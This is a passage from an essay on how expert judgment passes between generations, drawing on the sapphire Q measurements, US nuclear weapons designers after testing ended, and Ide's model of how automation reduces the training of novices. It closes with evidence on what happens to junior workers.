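*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a skill that took longer to pass on. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how long it keeps ringing after it is struck. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

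In 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they asked him about this, he checked his notebooks and said the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

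The Glasgow team still believed him. Their leader explained that they had watched him correctly predict which small changes would improve a measurement and which would make it worse. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

Trust kept them working long enough to succeed, but the same trust in a mistaken teacher would have wasted their time. Their trust was reasonable here because a crystal can lose energy in many ways, but very little can make it ring for too long, so an honest mistake usually gives a low reading. Most trainee reviewers lack this protection, because a mentor can easily be too strict or too lenient. They would do better to ask how often the mentor's past verdicts proved right.

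The Glasgow team mainly learned patience from the visits. They had tended to accept a result after several similar readings in a morning, whereas the Russian would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He also saved time by doing rough trials before the final measurement. Some details were hard to put into words, such as how much grease the thread holding the crystal needed. He sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

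Collins calls one of the obstacles "mismatched salience". The expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask. They can often solve this by watching each other work.

He also suggests that scientists report how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a team would write that its first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A reviewer could leave similar notes for a successor. A successor who reads that one type of case usually takes an hour and several changes of mind is less likely to settle for a first impression.

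### Weapons designers who learned from tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, but its weapons laboratories must still assess each year whether the ageing stockpile remains reliable. They must do this without detonating a weapon, whereas the laser builders could switch on a laser to see whether it worked.

Around 1990, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed current and retired staff at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two main US laboratories for designing nuclear weapons. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) reprints their study. The designers predicted how a weapon would perform using enormous computer programs, which they called codes. The codes were only approximations, so the designers also needed a feel for which parts of the output to trust. They developed it over years of comparing predictions with test results. One designer had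 tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook, but found it "too dynamic" to write down.

Designers also reviewed damaged parts. When a part got a nick or a scratch during manufacture, the factory could send a report to the laboratory, and a designer would decide whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much.

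A new designer, even one with a background in relevant physics, needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers worked alongside senior designers, who checked their computer results and interpretations. Every design also had to get through a fierce review by colleagues. One designer estimated that perhaps one proposal in 20 reached the test schedule, and said he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their ideas. The test could then prove even the most senior reviewer wrong.

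In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers in 1995. They said the number was shrinking fast as people retired or left.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had reasons to exaggerate how much their judgment mattered. Some of their statements were part of a campaign against a ban on testing, and their own jobs were at risk. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Designers recalled that confidence in the codes grew during the pause, especially as senior staff left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After the pause, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. This is a single episode, recalled decades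 later, but the designers' growing confidence had clearly not come from better evidence.

### Judging the stockpile without tests

After 1992, the laboratories replaced testing with a programme called science-based stockpile stewardship. It combines computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and regular inspection of the weapons.

In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and former staff to discuss its future. Many of their worries were about designers losing their judgment. One participant expected that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. This risk comes from incentives as much as from a lack of skill, and a test would have exposed errors from either cause. The group also discussed whether the country should consider giving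 up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons if it could no longer test them.

Another senior figure imagined inspectors noticing, 20 years later, that a stored weapon looked different. They would ask the laboratory whether it was still safe and would still work, and he wondered whether they could rely on the answer. Those 20 years have now passed. Someone who joined a laboratory at 25 and finished ten years of training just as testing stopped would be 69 in 2026, so most of the people who assess the stockpile today must have learned from older colleagues, simulations, laboratory experiments and records of past tests.

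The successors may still be better informed than their predecessors. Computers are far more powerful than in 1992, and simulations are more detailed. Designers also learned less from tests than one might expect. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a test mostly gave a combined result for everything that happened, so several models could explain it. A code could be right for the wrong reasons, and a designer could learn the wrong lesson from its success. In a laboratory, scientists can study one process at a time and repeat the experiment. The designers also thought they now understood the problems that had surprised them after the earlier pause in testing.

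These are good evidence that the laboratories understand the separate processes better than before. They are weaker evidence that people can judge how a whole weapon would behave, because only a full test checks that directly. The designers also thought that the weapons of 1958 had been more forgiving than later ones. Old test results are a good guide to a weapon that has hardly changed, so much depends on how far the stockpile has moved from the tested designs.

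The laboratories could examine younger designers by asking them to predict the results of old tests they had never seen. But designers at the time adjusted their codes to fit past tests, so the younger designers could get the right answer from a code without using any judgment. It would be fairer to ask them where an unadjusted code would go wrong.

### Cases, correction and outcomes

A trainee can learn unwritten judgment by working on the same cases as a mentor, having the mentor correct mistakes, and finding out how the cases turned out. The Glasgow physicists did all three. They worked on one machine with the Russian, who changed what they were doing, and they could see from the machine whether the change had helped.

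An organisation can lose its mentors, the outcomes that show whether their judgments were right, or the cases trainees learn from, and still keep the other two. During the pause in testing that began in 1958, some mentors left, while the younger designers still had the codes and the weapons to work on. After 1992, the laboratories at first still had their experienced designers, but no new test could show whether those designers were right. If software takes over the routine work, the mentors and the outcomes may both remain, but trainees have fewer cases to discuss with their mentors.

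When judgments can't be checked against outcomes, a mentor can pass on a mistake as effectively as a skill. Suppose a senior reviewer wrongly believes that one kind of scratch is harmless. A trainee who learns this will agree with the reviewer, and the laboratory may take their agreement as a sign that the training has worked. Plentiful feedback on outcomes can partly make up for the lack of a mentor. Some of the adults who learned to sense abnormal mammograms had only right-or-wrong feedback.

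The damage can take a long time to appear, because people who remember the tests can go on working for decades after testing stops. An organisation that waits until its assessments look worse may find that nobody is left who could train the next generation.

### When machines do the junior work

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what happens when machines take over the routine work through which people learn. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and a novice who works for an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

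Each project needs one expert and a fixed amount of routine work, N. Machines can do part of it, I, and novices do the rest. An expert who runs a project therefore hires N − I novices, a number the model requires to be greater than one. There are as many novices as experts and every novice gets a job, so only some of the experts can run projects:

share of experts who run projects = 1 ÷ (N − I)

Only the most skilled experts train novices, because the others can't profit at the going wage for novices. If N − I is 4, the best quarter of experts train all the novices, and the next generation is more skilled than the last.

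Now suppose better machines reduce N − I from 4 to 2. The best experts need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer hire work for experts who previously had no projects. Every novice still has a job, but the best half of experts now do the training instead of the best quarter.

The table uses invented numbers to show the consequences. It assumes that experts become 16 times rarer each time skill doubles, so skill grows by a factor of (N − I)^(1/4) per generation. For simplicity, it leaves out the cost of the machines and any advantage they have over novices in doing the work.

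| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices per active expert | 4 | 2 |
| Experts who train novices | Best 25% | Best 50% |
| Novices with a job | 100% | 100% |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Growth per generation | 41% | 19% |
| Output three generations later | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Automation raises output by 68% at first because twice as many experts can run projects. But skill then grows more slowly, so an economy that had not automated would catch up after three generations and be ahead from then on. If the machines were also better than novices at the routine work, catching up would take longer.

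Novices can't pay the best experts to keep training them, because they start with no savings and can't borrow against skills that a lender can neither verify nor repossess. The most they can offer is to work for free, and automation makes that work less valuable. The best experts also have little reason to consider what their former novices will later earn, because they get no share of it.

The result can reverse if machines save experts enough time to take on more projects. In the example, the best experts would have to run twice as many projects to keep training four novices each. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because the technology has saved limited time so far or because experts can only attend to so much at once. In the model, technology that creates new work for novices increases growth because the best experts then hire more of them.

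The model is simplified in ways that matter for reviewers. In its basic version, novices learn only by working for an expert, so software teaches them nothing. That is too pessimistic for jobs like customer support, where agents who had used an AI tool kept some of what they had learned from it when it was down. Skill also passes on perfectly in the model, which is too optimistic when a mentor has learned the wrong lessons and there are no outcomes to correct them.

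### What happens to junior workers

Ide cites some direct evidence that working near experienced people helps. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) used office closures and return-to-office rules at a large American company to compare software engineers. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Feedback on code is a form of review, so they were probably also learning what reviewers look for.

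The evidence on hiring is less direct. Ide cites five studies, published between 2024 and 2026, in which junior workers' employment fared worse in occupations more exposed to AI. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior work, though other changes in those occupations could also have contributed. The studies compare whole occupations, so they don't show whether organisations are training fewer reviewers. They also don't follow workers to their next jobs. According to press reports that Ide mentions, some graduates may be going to smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model predicts this kind of movement, but a few anecdotes can't show how common it is.

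A company that wants to replace its best reviewers one day should therefore track who its trainees work with as well as how many it hires. It could set aside some routine cases for trainees to judge alongside those reviewers, even if software would be cheaper. But the company may not benefit. Emanuel and colleagues also found that the young engineers who had worked beside experienced coworkers were more likely to be hired away.
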